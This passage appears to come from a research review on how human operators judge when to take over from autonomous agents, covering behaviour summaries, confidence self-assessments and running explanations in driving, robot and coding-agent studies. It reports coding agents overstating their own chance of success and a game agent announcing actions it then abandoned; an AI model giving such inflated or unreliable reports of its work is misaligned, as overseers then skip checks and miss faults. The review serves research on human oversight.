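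The same idea can be extended to takeovers. Let m(s, S) be the probability that the operator takes over in state s after watching summary S, and m(s, ∅) the probability without any summary. Then the benefit of the summary is roughly

sum over states of d(s) × [m(s, S) − m(s, ∅)] × [Takeover(s) − Leave(s)]

where d(s) is how often the state comes up, and Takeover(s) and Leave(s) are the two sides of the takeover rule. The cost, the duration and the human's skill all enter through Takeover(s). The formula is only approximate because each takeover changes which states come later. A more exact method would be to simulate whole drives with a modelled operator and compare the total scores.

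On the invented road, the agent scores 10 on a good segment and 2 on a bad one. The operator usually scores 9, but only 4 in fog. Four clips might have the following effects.

| What the clip shows | What the operator does differently | Benefit if a takeover costs 3 | Benefit if it costs 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car fails where markings are faded | Takes over on 6 more bad segments | +24 | −6 |
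| The car fails in fog | Takes over on 4 more bad segments | −4 | −24 |
| The car handles roundabouts well | Stops taking over on 5 good segments | +20 | +45 |
| The car changes lanes pointlessly on an empty road | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

A clip of a failure can do harm if it prompts takeovers that aren't worth their cost. If operators would otherwise intervene needlessly, the most valuable clip can be one of ordinary competent driving. The best clip depends on the cost of a takeover, but the three scores of Menkes and colleagues would rank the clips the same way at both costs.

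If designers could calculate Takeover(s) and Leave(s) for every state, they might as well let a computer decide when to switch control. Mozannar and colleagues answer a similar objection by pointing out that law or accountability may require a person to make the final decision, and that people can notice unexpected errors or use information that the AI lacks. For a car, designers might also be able to calculate these values in a simulator, where they know every vehicle's position, but not on a real road.

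The hardest part to supply would be m, the model of what operators do after watching the clips. It would have to account for people who infer goals as well as people who imitate, and for the effect of a dramatic crash. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured part of what such a model needs in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. They recorded how people performed without the AI, and when other people relied on it without any training. Their algorithm then looked for groups of similar cases where people's usual reliance on the AI led to avoidable errors, and a language model described each group.

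Teaching people these descriptions raised the team's accuracy by 5.2% when they had to spot traffic lights in noisy images taken from a car's viewpoint. It had no effect on accuracy for multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. The traffic-light result is more relevant to drivers, but the participants judged still images and did not have to anticipate a failure while a car was moving.

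### Clips on request and written summaries

Any fixed summary may omit the situation an operator is worried about. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users request clips by choosing conditions from menus, such as a car starting in lane 1 behind another vehicle and ending in lane 4. The version for highway driving allows 30,000 different requests. In a test, people who knew something about AI were better at finding an agent's faulty behaviour with ASQ-IT than with a fixed summary. Users can check a suspicion about the agent this way, but they have to think of the situation first, and the system can only find clips among the agent's recorded runs.

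A written summary can state a pattern that viewers of clips would have to work out for themselves. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) used a language model to summarise the agent's behaviour from descriptions of 50 episodes. According to one summary, an agent that usually avoided moving obstacles became inconsistent when they were close together, a condition an operator could watch for. People identified agents from these summaries at least as well as from HIGHLIGHTS videos. In *From Actions to Words*, a later study by Hallak, Amir and others, 75.5% of participants preferred the written summaries to demonstrations. These results don't show that the summaries would help people take over at better times, and a language model can also describe patterns that aren't there.

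### Showing what an update has changed

When developers update an agent, operators need to know which of their old expectations are now wrong. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) compared four ways of presenting an update. The 280 participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a small board with lava, and corrected actions they disagreed with. The system then chose a new policy from a set of ready-made ones, favouring those that agreed with the corrections. This happened five times.

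One group only read that the agent had changed, and the system adopted every update automatically. The others watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. They saw the board they had just given feedback on, a random board, or the board where the two policies' scores differed most. Solomon and colleagues judged each choice by the policies' average scores across 18 boards.

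People who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly more often than any other group. The gap was widest when an update had made the agent worse. In those cases, they chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the feedback board again, which is worse than random guessing. The system had selected the update to agree with people's corrections, so the update was likely to look good on a board where they had made some of those corrections.

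Seeing the feedback board again did help people judge whether the agent had improved on that board. When it had, they chose correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the largest difference. The two groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations overall (4.98 against 4.90), so asking people which format they liked would not have revealed the weakness of showing the feedback board again.

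At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play a round for a bonus. People who let the agent play had better agents, on average, than people who played themselves, but only in the group that had seen the largest differences. This is evidence that the group's trust was better calibrated, although participants couldn't take over from the agent partway through the round.

Showing the board with the largest difference can mislead too. Suppose an update gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 10 on the last. It is better on average, but viewers shown only the last board would probably reject it. Rejecting it might be sensible if the loss were a crash. But an operator who can take over could instead accept the update and intervene on that board. For that operator, the most useful clips would show where the update changed whether intervening is worthwhile, which need not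 be where the two policies' scores differ most.

### Teaching with examples of errors

Most summaries show only what the agent really does. Narayan tested whether people would learn more by correcting erroneous examples, a method borrowed from mathematics lessons in which pupils find the mistake in a wrong solution. Each example showed a path that the robot would not take. Narayan chose these paths from the most common wrong answers in an earlier study, so that each reflected a real misconception, such as underestimating how strongly the robot avoids mud.

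In the experiment, 39 participants learned about two simulated robots from the same demonstrations but practised in different ways. One group predicted the robot's path in new situations, a second also explained its predictions, and a third explained what was wrong with an erroneous path and then corrected it. Everyone took a test straight away, and 30 people returned for another test 24 to 36 hours later.

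The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The third group did not do significantly better on either test, and its members did not feel that they understood the robots better. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests, while the first group got slightly worse. Narayan takes this as a sign that explaining helps people remember, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59 for the number of correct paths). Only eight to twelve people from each group took the second test, and Narayan estimates that a proper study would need at least 20 per group and perhaps 40.

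The idea still deserves a larger trial, because an operator may need to remember a summary for weeks before the fault appears. Narayan's robots always took the best path for their rewards, so they had no faults for people to learn. A trial for operators could use a car like the one in Menkes and colleagues' study. It could show people the car driving smoothly in the leftmost lane and ask them to explain why the real car wouldn't drive like that. Some might later remember the smooth driving and forget the correction, so the trial should test them after a delay and let them take control during the test.

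## Can the agent warn the operator that it is likely to fail?

Clips and written summaries leave the operator to judge whether the agent will cope with the task ahead. The agent can also estimate its own chance of success and give that estimate to the operator in a self-assessment report. For example, a car might tell its driver before a trip that it has low confidence in today's route, without explaining how it chooses a lane.

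### A forecast instead of an account of behaviour

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) points out that most explanations of an agent's decisions assume it can do the task. Self-assessment addresses only whether the decisions are good enough for the task, without explaining them.

A warning from the agent saves the operator work. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, argue that judging a complex agent's limits while it runs is so burdensome that people should delegate this to the agent. But the operator then learns little that carries over to other situations. Watching a car fail at faded road markings teaches an operator to recognise the same problem later, but an operator who only reads "low confidence" needs a new report for every journey.

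Like any other explanation of the agent, a forecast also leaves operators to judge for themselves how much better they would do.

### How a robot works out its confidence

Israelsen and colleagues developed Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, a framework that splits an agent's confidence into five factors: whether it has understood the user's request, whether its model of the world is accurate, whether its planning method finds good plans, what outcome it should expect, and how well it has done on similar tasks.

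The expected outcome comes from simulation. The agent runs the task many times in its model of the world and records the total reward each time. Someone chooses a threshold that separates acceptable totals from unacceptable ones. Let G be the average amount by which the runs exceed the threshold, counting a run below it as zero, and L the average shortfall, counting a run above it as zero. In its simplest form, the outcome assessment is

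(G − L) / (G + L)

which runs from −1, when every run falls short, to 1, when none does.

This score can distinguish between agents with the same average reward. An agent that always earns 50 points and one that earns 300 half the time and −200 otherwise both average 50. With a threshold of zero, the first scores 1 and the second scores 0.2.

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, ran 100 simulations per task and reported the result as one of five phrases. Their robot lost 1 point per move, gained 100 for reaching its goal and lost 100 for falling into a crater. Suppose a successful run takes 30 moves and scores 70, while a failed run ends in a crater after 20 moves and scores −120. With their threshold of zero, the phrases would be as follows.

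| Simulations that reach the goal | G | L | Outcome assessment | Reported confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | 66.5 | 6 | 0.83 | Very good |
| 80 of 100 | 56 | 24 | 0.40 | Good |
| 60 of 100 | 42 | 48 | −0.07 | Fair |
| 50 of 100 | 35 | 60 | −0.26 | Bad |
| 10 of 100 | 7 | 108 | −0.88 | Very bad |

(The formula printed in the 2022 paper differs from this one. It leaves out a logarithm in the original definition, and with a threshold of zero it can't produce a negative score. Since people in the experiment did see "bad" and "very bad", this is probably a misprint.)

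The phrases are coarse. In this example, "very good" covers every success rate above about 92%, so it could describe a robot that falls into a crater on one journey in thirteen. That is a higher risk than the one in fifteen at which a takeover was already worthwhile on the invented road with severe failures. The phrase also describes the journey as a whole, so the operator can't tell from it where the trouble will occur.

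A deeper limitation is that the agent makes the forecast with its own model of the world. If a car's model contains no roadworks, none of its simulated drives will include any. Israelsen and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who lack a skill also lack the knowledge to notice. The other factors can act as a check, since low confidence in the world model should cast doubt on the expected outcome. But the agent usually has to supply the data for those factors too.

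### Steering a robot around craters

Israelsen and colleagues describe an earlier online experiment in which 255 people approved or cancelled trips by a simulated delivery vehicle that a pursuer might capture. People lost a lot if they approved a trip that ended in capture and a little if they cancelled. Those who saw reports on both the expected outcome and the quality of the planning did better than the other groups. But participants decided only once, before the vehicle set off.

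Conlon and colleagues let people take over at any time. They recruited 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a grid with obstacles, craters and patches of debris. A map showed the robot, the goal, and anything near the robot or along the route so far. People could let the robot drive, steer it themselves, or abort the mission. Falling into a crater ended the task whoever was driving, but debris knocked the robot off course only when it was driving itself.

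The researchers varied the robot and its reports between participants. Some people had a robot that followed a good policy, and others had one that moved at random about half the time. Some got informed reports based on the simulations, and others got reports chosen at random from the five phrases. Nobody knew which kind they had. Everyone also did some tasks without a report.

The operator started each task with 5 bonus points and lost 5 if the task failed, 3 for aborting it, and 0.1 for each move made by hand. Under these rules, aborting was better than leaving the robot alone only if the robot had more than a 60% chance of failing. Steering by hand across five squares of debris took away half a point, so it was worthwhile if it lowered the chance of failure by roughly ten percentage points. Steering for 30 squares took away as many points as aborting.

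There were significantly fewer failures with informed reports than with no reports (p < 0.0001). Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association from 0 to 1) of 0.22. The standard formula gives about 0.15 from their figures, which would usually count as small. Their test also treats 904 tasks as independent although each person did several, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

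People also aborted more missions when they had a report. Conlon and colleagues suggest that the reports alerted them to difficult tasks. Some of the drop in failures may therefore come from the extra aborts. Aborting was worthwhile only if at least three in five of those missions would have failed. The paper doesn't give the points people earned or estimate how many of the aborted missions the robot would have completed, so we can't tell whether the extra aborts were worthwhile.

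To see whether people steered more when the robot's confidence was low, the researchers calculated a control share:

(robot's moves − person's moves) / (robot's moves + person's moves)

The control share is 1 if the robot makes every move and −1 if the person does. With informed reports, people steered significantly more when the report was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "good" or "very good". This suggests that people did more than become generally warier or more relaxed. But the control share doesn't show whether they took over at the debris or on open ground.

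Informed reports slightly raised people's stated trust in the robot, measured by ratings of its capability and reliability, but neither increase was significant (p = 0.06 and p = 0.25). How well the robot drove had a large effect on both ratings. However, the team's companion paper, *'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'* (2022), reports increased trust and better performance.

Conlon and colleagues observed that people tended to follow a report "regardless of its accuracy", even when it was random. A random "very bad" prompted people to steer, and a random "very good" prompted them to let the robot drive. The researchers left random reports out of their tests of failures and trust, so the experiment doesn't establish whether a random report was worse than none.

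Even the informed reports may have been too optimistic for some robots. As the paper describes them, the simulations used the good policy. If so, a robot that moved at random half the time based its forecasts on much better driving than its own.

### Updating the forecast during the task

A forecast made at the start can go out of date, for example when something falls across the robot's path. Repeating all the simulations every second would be slow, so *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) proposes repeating them only after a surprise. At each step the robot uses its simulations' predictions to calculate a surprise index, which is the total probability of all observations less likely than the one it just made. Suppose the simulations put the robot 4 metres along its path after ten seconds, with a standard deviation of half a metre. If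 it has covered only 3 metres, the index is about 0.05. A low index triggers a new forecast, which makes the self-assessment "event-triggered".

The first test of updated forecasts involved no people. A simulated robot chose among three delivery points according to its confidence and attempted 100 deliveries in each condition. Updating the forecast made no difference when the obstacles stayed still, but when they moved after the tenth step, the robot completed significantly more deliveries with updated forecasts than with a single one.

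*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) applied the method to a real wheeled robot. The surprise index averaged 0.91 when the robot's world model included some sandbags on its path, 0.60 when the model left them out, and 0.26 when an unexpected box blocked the way. In simulation, calculating the index took 0.003 seconds, but a new forecast took 46 seconds on average. A slow ground robot can stand still for that long, but a car at 100 kilometres an hour would travel 1.3 kilometres. Designers can make the trigger less sensitive to save time, but then the operator will more often see an old forecast.

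In ten demonstrations, a box appeared in front of the robot, which stopped and then reported "very bad confidence". The operator steered it round the box and handed back control. The robot then reported "very good confidence" and finished the journey. The operator was the paper's first author, who knew about the box. The warning also came after the robot had stopped, when an ordinary operator could have seen that it was stuck. In the Q-OIL experiment, people intervened after stalls without any forecast.

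A surprise index is more useful if it falls before anything visible goes wrong. It can't warn the operator when the agent's predictions and observations share a mistake. For example, a self-driving car that has misclassified a red light as green may detect nothing that conflicts with its predictions until another car crosses its path.

The team has since studied a harder form of supervision. In *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, 21 people did other tasks while using a real robot that updated its forecasts. Warnings should matter most to someone who isn't watching the robot all the time, but the project page gives no results.

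### Robots that show what they cannot do

Low confidence doesn't tell the operator what is wrong. In *Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018), a simulated robot shows what is wrong through movement. When a robot arm can't lift a heavy cup, its hand stays where it is, and an observer may not realise that it is trying to lift anything. The method keeps the hand on the cup and searches for a smooth movement in which the elbow, shoulder and base do what the hand would have done. The robot raises its elbow, lowers it, and repeats this twice.

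The same method produced movements for pushing a shelf that won't move, pulling open a locked cabinet and turning a locked door handle. These movements gave people a better understanding of what the robot was trying to do and why it couldn't than simply repeating the failed action did. People also thought better of the robot and were more willing to work with it again.

The cause of the failure can change what the operator should do. If the cup is too heavy for the arm, emptying it would be better than taking over the controls, because the operator would be moving the same arm. If the robot has gripped the cup badly, a takeover may solve the problem. However, the method works only after the robot has recognised that it can't continue, so it suits a stuck arm better than a car approaching a junction.

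### Can language-model agents forecast their own success?

A language-model agent usually has no simulator in which to try a task 100 times. The simplest alternative is to ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that fix problems in software projects, using 100 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 100 lines across four files. A separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before the agent started, at three points during the work, and after it finished.

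| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | After finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The agent's forecasts fell during the work by nearly as much when it was going to succeed as when it was going to fail, so the decline is weak evidence that it was becoming aware of failure. The average forecasts for successes and failures stayed within five percentage points of each other. Halfway through, Claude's average forecast was only ten points too high, but an operator who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have stopped attempts that were going to succeed as well as those that were going to fail.

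Kaddour and colleagues also measured how often a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 50%. Forecasts made before starting a task reached 62% for GPT, 53% for Gemini and 64% for Claude. Forecasts made after finishing were slightly worse for all three, but the differences were not significant. The researchers suspect that a plausible-looking solution distracts the model from how hard the task is. Under the bell-curve assumptions behind d′, the best figure, 64%, corresponds to a sensitivity of about 0.5, compared with 2.1 for the ordinary operator on the invented road.

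A prediction from a second model would have been little help. Before the agents started, the three models' predictions of whether a task would succeed matched in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those matching predictions were right.

Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs worked better than asking whether the solution was correct. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would still drop the new field and gave the fix a 25% chance, and it did fail. Across all three models, the share of failed tasks with a forecast of at least 70% dropped from 72% to 45%. For GPT, though, the new instruction lowered forecasts for successes and failures almost equally, so the model got no better at telling them apart. For Gemini and Claude, forecasts fell more on failures, but with only 100 tasks this could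 be chance.

The reviewing copies could read files but not run tests. Coding agents can normally do both, so their forecasts may be better in practice. The models are also no longer the latest, but measurements from October 2026 still show overconfidence. In *Blind Spots* (2026), agents read a description of a command-line task and estimated their chance of success before acting. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On harder tasks, the gaps were 15 and 41 points because forecasts fell by less than success rates did. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also found that agents on long, specialised tasks overestimated their scores on average. The smallest model did so most, and more reasoning made almost no difference.

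Developers can train agents to make better forecasts of their own success or failure. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent for stating a confidence that matches the eventual result. In two text-based games, the method gave a useful early warning without lowering the agent's success rate. Results on a simulated shopping site were inconclusive. The agent mainly learned to predict which tasks it would fail, rather than which of several attempts at the same task would fail. Such predictions would help someone decide whether to hand over a task, or help an agent decide when to stop and ask. They are less useful to an operator who has already handed over the task and wants to know whether to intervene in the current attempt.

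### When an overconfident report is worse than none

Suppose a developer receives 100 patches from an agent that gets 35% of them right. Checking a patch takes one hour, and a fault that slips through adds three hours of work later. A developer who knows the agent's record expects an unchecked patch to add almost two hours (0.65 × 3), so they check all of them, which takes 100 hours. Now suppose the agent reports a 73% chance of success each time and the developer believes it. The developer expects an unchecked patch to add only 0.81 hours (0.27 × 3), so they check none. The 65 faulty patches then add 195 hours of work.

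The report does harm here because it replaces a better estimate. Operators who know an agent's record, or who have just noticed something odd, already have a good estimate. The crater experiment suggests that many would abandon it, since many participants followed reports unrelated to the task. Reading "73%" would not harm a developer who already assumed that the agent was nearly always right, because that developer would have checked nothing anyway.

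Reports that are too gloomy also cause mistakes, but usually cheaper ones if the agent's failures are severe.

Israelsen and colleagues recommend the Brier score, a simple check that can identify such a report before anyone relies on it. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. If an agent succeeds 35% of the time, a forecast of 73% on every task scores 0.37, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get for an uninformative forecast of 50% on every task.

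If the agent's forecasts are consistently too high, developers can correct them using past results. Kaddour and colleagues did this for the forecasts GPT made after finishing its tasks, and cut the average gap between forecast and actual success rates from 42 percentage points to 1. In the example, the developer would see about 35% on each patch and go back to checking them all. The correction removes the harm, but it doesn't show which patches need checking most, because patches with the same original forecast get the same corrected forecast whether they succeed or fail. The correction may also stop working when the agent or its tasks change.

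Operators could also see evidence beside the forecast. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) showed people reports before a robot attempted a household task. For one task, the robot estimated that it would succeed three times in five at putting a can in a basket, and that it might fail by dropping the can on the counter. The report also included the robot's record of 7 successes in 10 attempts at a similar task. An operator who knows the likely failure can watch for it, and can use the record to question a robot that forecasts a 90% chance of success after failing half of its similar tasks.

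## Do explanations given while the agent is running help or mislead?

A forecast of success can make the operator watch more closely, but it rarely shows what the agent is responding to at a given moment. Local explanations, which account for single decisions, could show this. For learned policies, researchers have built saliency maps, breakdowns of the expected reward, answers to "why not" questions, and short status messages. An operator can use some of these much more quickly than others.

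### What each explanation shows at a red light

A saliency map is a heat map of the agent's input. One way to make it is to change part of the input, for example by erasing a vehicle, and measure how much the agent's Q-values change. Parts that cause a large change appear bright. At a red light, a bright patch on the signal would show the driver that the signal affects the car's decision. It wouldn't show whether the car has identified the light as red or green, so the driver couldn't tell whether the car will stop. A dark patch is a better warning that the car may not stop, although it might be about to brake for another reason, such as a queue ahead.

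People also need practice with these maps. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people's accuracy with saliency maps of a Pacman agent rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second.

Reward decomposition splits each Q-value into parts, one for each source of reward:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

The agent learns each part separately, and a display shows the parts as bars. In this invented example, the car chooses whichever action has the higher total.

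| Source of reward | Braking | Holding speed | Holding speed, if the car has missed the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | −10 | +15 | +15 |
| Comfort | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | +95 | −215 | +95 |
| Total | 80 | −200 | 110 |

A car that has missed the light will hold its speed, because 110 is more than 80. The bars would reveal the mistake, since the safety bar for holding speed should be far below zero. But the driver would have to find that bar among several and know what it should look like while the car approaches the junction.

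Operators often want to know why an agent did one thing instead of another. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes an interface that answers such questions by training a decision tree to imitate the agent's policy. The tree shows which features of the situation led to the agent's choice and which would have led to the alternative. Non-experts trusted agents more and understood them better with this interface than with written explanations. But asking "why aren't you braking?" takes time, and a driver who thinks to ask has already noticed the problem. The answer also comes from the tree, which may differ from the policy in exactly the cases where the policy is wrong.

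Other methods answer "what if" questions. *Experiential Explanations For Reinforcement Learning* describes a technique that trains extra models alongside the policy to learn how each source of reward influences the agent in different states. In two studies, people who saw its explanations predicted the agent's actions better than people who saw other standard types of explanation. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) map how quantities in a strategy game, such as the number of each type of unit, affect one another. Experts found the maps useful for inspecting an agent's strategy, but studying them takes time.

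A status message states what the agent is doing or about to do, such as "braking for the light". The driver can understand it almost at once and compare it with the road. The message gives little or no reasoning, and it helps only if the agent then does what it announced.

### Saliency maps and reward bars in a strategy game

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested saliency maps and reward bars on 124 people who had never taken a course in AI. The agent played a simple war game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. Participants predicted which object it would attack, then saw what it did, with saliency maps, reward bars, both or no explanation. At the end they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

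Only the group that had seen both types of explanation scored significantly higher than the group that had seen neither (p = 0.005). Either type may still help without the other. With the groups pooled, people who had seen reward bars scored significantly higher than people who hadn't (p = 0.012). People who had seen saliency maps also scored higher than those who hadn't, but the evidence for this difference was weaker (p = 0.086).

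The bars also exposed a flaw in the agent's Q-values. During training, the agent sometimes acted at random, which included attacking its own side. It no longer made those attacks, but its Q-values still included a penalty for them. Eight people noticed this exaggerated penalty, and all eight had seen the bars. Noticing it would be valuable to a developer but might help an operator less, because the flaw seldom showed in what the agent did.

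Predictions matter more than descriptions to someone who has to intervene, and the results for predictions were mixed. At four of the decision points, at least 75% of people without explanations predicted correctly, which left little for an explanation to add. At three others, people with both types of explanation were the least accurate and people with neither were the most accurate. Anderson and colleagues suggest that people with both types had too much information to weigh. They tried to account for everything they had seen, while one person without explanations correctly picked the enemy with the lowest health.

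Explanations did not reliably help when the agent did something surprising, which is when they might be expected to help most. At two points where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group did no better than guessing. At one of these points, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong. At a third point, where the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of protecting a friend, 77% of participants were wrong, but most of those who were right had seen the bars.

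Participants took a long time to use the explanations. They had 12 minutes for the first decision point and 8 for each of the others, and people who saw both maps and bars still accounted for 63% of the cases in which time ran out. The extra time they took was more than the extra time for maps and the extra time for bars combined. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that these displays can teach people about an agent between runs, but it doesn't show that they would help a driver who is deciding whether to brake.

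### Status messages in a fast game

Short messages avoid the problem of reading time. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested them in Overcooked-AI, a cooking game in which a person and an agent prepare soup together. The agent has a hierarchical policy, in which a higher level picks one of twelve subtasks, such as fetching an onion, and a lower level works out the movements. The messages therefore came from the agent's own decisions, so no separate model was needed to infer its reasons.

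The higher level makes a new choice at every time step, and eight students in a pilot found a constant stream of messages overwhelming. Fernandes and Sardinha then limited the messages to moments when they might help with coordination, such as when the person was in the agent's way, and left at least six seconds between messages.

In the experiment, 38 people each played four 80-second games. Fourteen had no messages, 14 had text at the bottom of the screen, and ten heard the same words. People without messages scored 125 points on average and people with them scored 114, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.136). Those with messages improved faster, by 9.3 points per game compared with 4.6 for those without (p = 0.087). If the improvement was steady, they started about 18 points behind and finished about 4 behind.

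The sample was large enough to detect only large effects, and nearly all the participants were experienced gamers. According to Fernandes and Sardinha, an earlier Minecraft experiment by Paleja and others found that status messages helped novices but full decision trees did not, and that explanations made experts perform worse. Experienced players may already know what a partner is likely to do, in which case a message only interrupts them.

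People who heard the agent's messages rated their bond with it 3.23 out of 7, compared with 4.26 for people shown text and 4.65 for people given no messages. Some people in the text group didn't notice the messages until the last game because they were watching the middle of the screen. Fernandes and Sardinha think speech made the agent seem like a partner making promises, which it then broke. One participant in the text group complained that the agent would announce one action and then do another.

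Each message accurately reported the subtask the agent had just chosen, but the policy had no plan beyond that subtask and could choose a different one a tenth of a second later. This matters more to an operator than to a fellow cook. A driver who reads "braking for the light" will probably take it as a forecast and wait. If the car then changes its choice, the message has delayed the takeover. Designers could announce an action only when the agent is committed to it, or withdraw the message as soon as the choice changes. Players also wanted the agent to commit to a plan and to respond when they made mistakes. They were sharing a kitchen with the agent, not supervising it, so the scores can't show whether messages would improve interventions.

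### Drivers with a few seconds

A driver taking over from an automated car may have to understand the situation and regain control within seconds. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, studied what makes such takeovers go well. In a simulator, 57 drivers did a memory task, or an easy version of it, while the car drove itself along a motorway. Seven seconds before the car would have run into a crash ahead, it beeped three times and showed a text alert. The driver then had to take over and change lanes.

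Liang and colleagues used 466 of these takeovers to build models that predict how quickly and how well drivers responded. Drivers with more situational awareness, a better grasp of what was around them and what would happen next, reacted faster. The quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, the gap between what a driver can handle and what the situation demands. More spare capacity generally went with smoother driving and better ratings from the drivers themselves.

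A message such as "crash in your lane" might raise a driver's awareness, but reading or listening to it uses up capacity that the driver needs for steering. This is an inference, because Liang and colleagues didn't vary the explanation. Part of their data on awareness and capacity also came from questionnaires that drivers filled in after each takeover, and drivers who had just done well may have remembered being more alert.

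The drivers in that experiment were told to take over at once. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examines the decision itself. A simulated car suggested whether to avoid another vehicle, overtake, or take a shorter route, and told drivers how often its suggestions were right. Drivers pressed a key to choose. The researchers judged these choices using 315 other people's ratings, from −10 to 10, of how much a driver gains or loses from each combination of suggestion and response. They then compared the drivers' average gain with the best they could have achieved.

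| Time to decide | Shortfall from the best achievable gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 49% |
| 1.5 seconds | 38% |
| 2.5 seconds | 24% |
| No limit | 15% |

The first three rows come from 54 drivers whose car was right 90% of the time, and the last row comes from an experiment with 54 drivers and several levels of accuracy. Rushed drivers tended to fall back on simple rules, such as taking the cautious option whatever the car suggested. Drivers with no time limit took 3.5 seconds to decide, on average. With a seven-second warning, that would leave 3.5 seconds to take in an explanation and steer round the crash.

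Under this measure, though, the "best" driver never overrules the car, which is right nine times in ten. Suppose the car suggests not avoiding another vehicle. Using the researchers' ratings, a driver who follows the suggestion gains 0.9 × 2.77 − 0.1 × 3.96, or about 2.1, on average, while one who avoids the vehicle anyway gains about 0.8. The same calculation favours following the suggestion in all three tasks. The shortfall therefore measures how well people use a suggestion under pressure, but not whether they would recognise when the car is wrong, which is also part of deciding when to take over.

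Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve these decisions by sounding three beeps before the suggestion, but only in situations where earlier drivers had tended to choose badly. Drivers reached 79% of the best achievable gain with these selective beeps, 41% when the beeps came every time, and 29% with none. Only eight people took part, so the sizes of these effects are very uncertain. Still, the result suggests that alerting people at the right moments, even without an explanation, may help more than giving a reason every time.

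An experiment can show that explanations improve takeovers only if it varies the explanation and measures what drivers do. Zhang and colleagues cite one such study, by Boelhouwer and others, in which a manual about the system did not help drivers with takeovers. In the research on adaptive cruise control, by contrast, drivers who understood the system's logic were better at overriding it. The results may differ because drivers who are given a manual do not necessarily understand the system.

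Much other work on automated cars measures attitudes rather than takeovers. Zhang and colleagues describe questionnaire studies of how risky or beneficial people think the cars are, and how those beliefs relate to trust. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues came closer to testing takeovers by showing people replayed road events online, but they also measured only beliefs. A driver who feels more comfortable after an explanation may be less inclined to intervene, whether or not the car is about to fail.

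### Accepting the agent's mistakes

The main objection to local explanations is that they can make people accept an AI's recommendation more often, whether it is right or wrong. The strongest evidence for this comes from tasks that don't involve vehicles. Bansal and colleagues found this effect in experiments where 1,626 people judged beer reviews, judged book reviews or answered law-school admission questions. They chose AI systems about as accurate as the participants, so that blindly following the AI would not be the best strategy. Everyone who had an AI's help saw its confidence, and some also saw highlighted words or written arguments.

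On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they were right 89% of the time when the AI's confidence was shown without highlighted words, and 88% with them. Explanations produced no significant gain on any of the three tasks. People tended to do better with explanations when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Explanations written by experts did not improve accuracy any further, although people liked them more.

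For an operator, leaving the agent alone is equivalent to accepting a recommendation, so an explanation with this effect would merely raise the threshold for intervening. The comparison with confidence figures also matters because a driver can read a number or a colour far faster than a reason. A reason therefore has to improve decisions enough to justify the extra seconds.

Participants' accounts suggest why the explanations did so little. Among those who had explanations and whose descriptions the researchers analysed, 42% mentioned using the explanations, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. Some used the highlighted words to skim the review faster. A reader who did this could easily miss a damning last sentence if the AI had highlighted a cheerful opening one.

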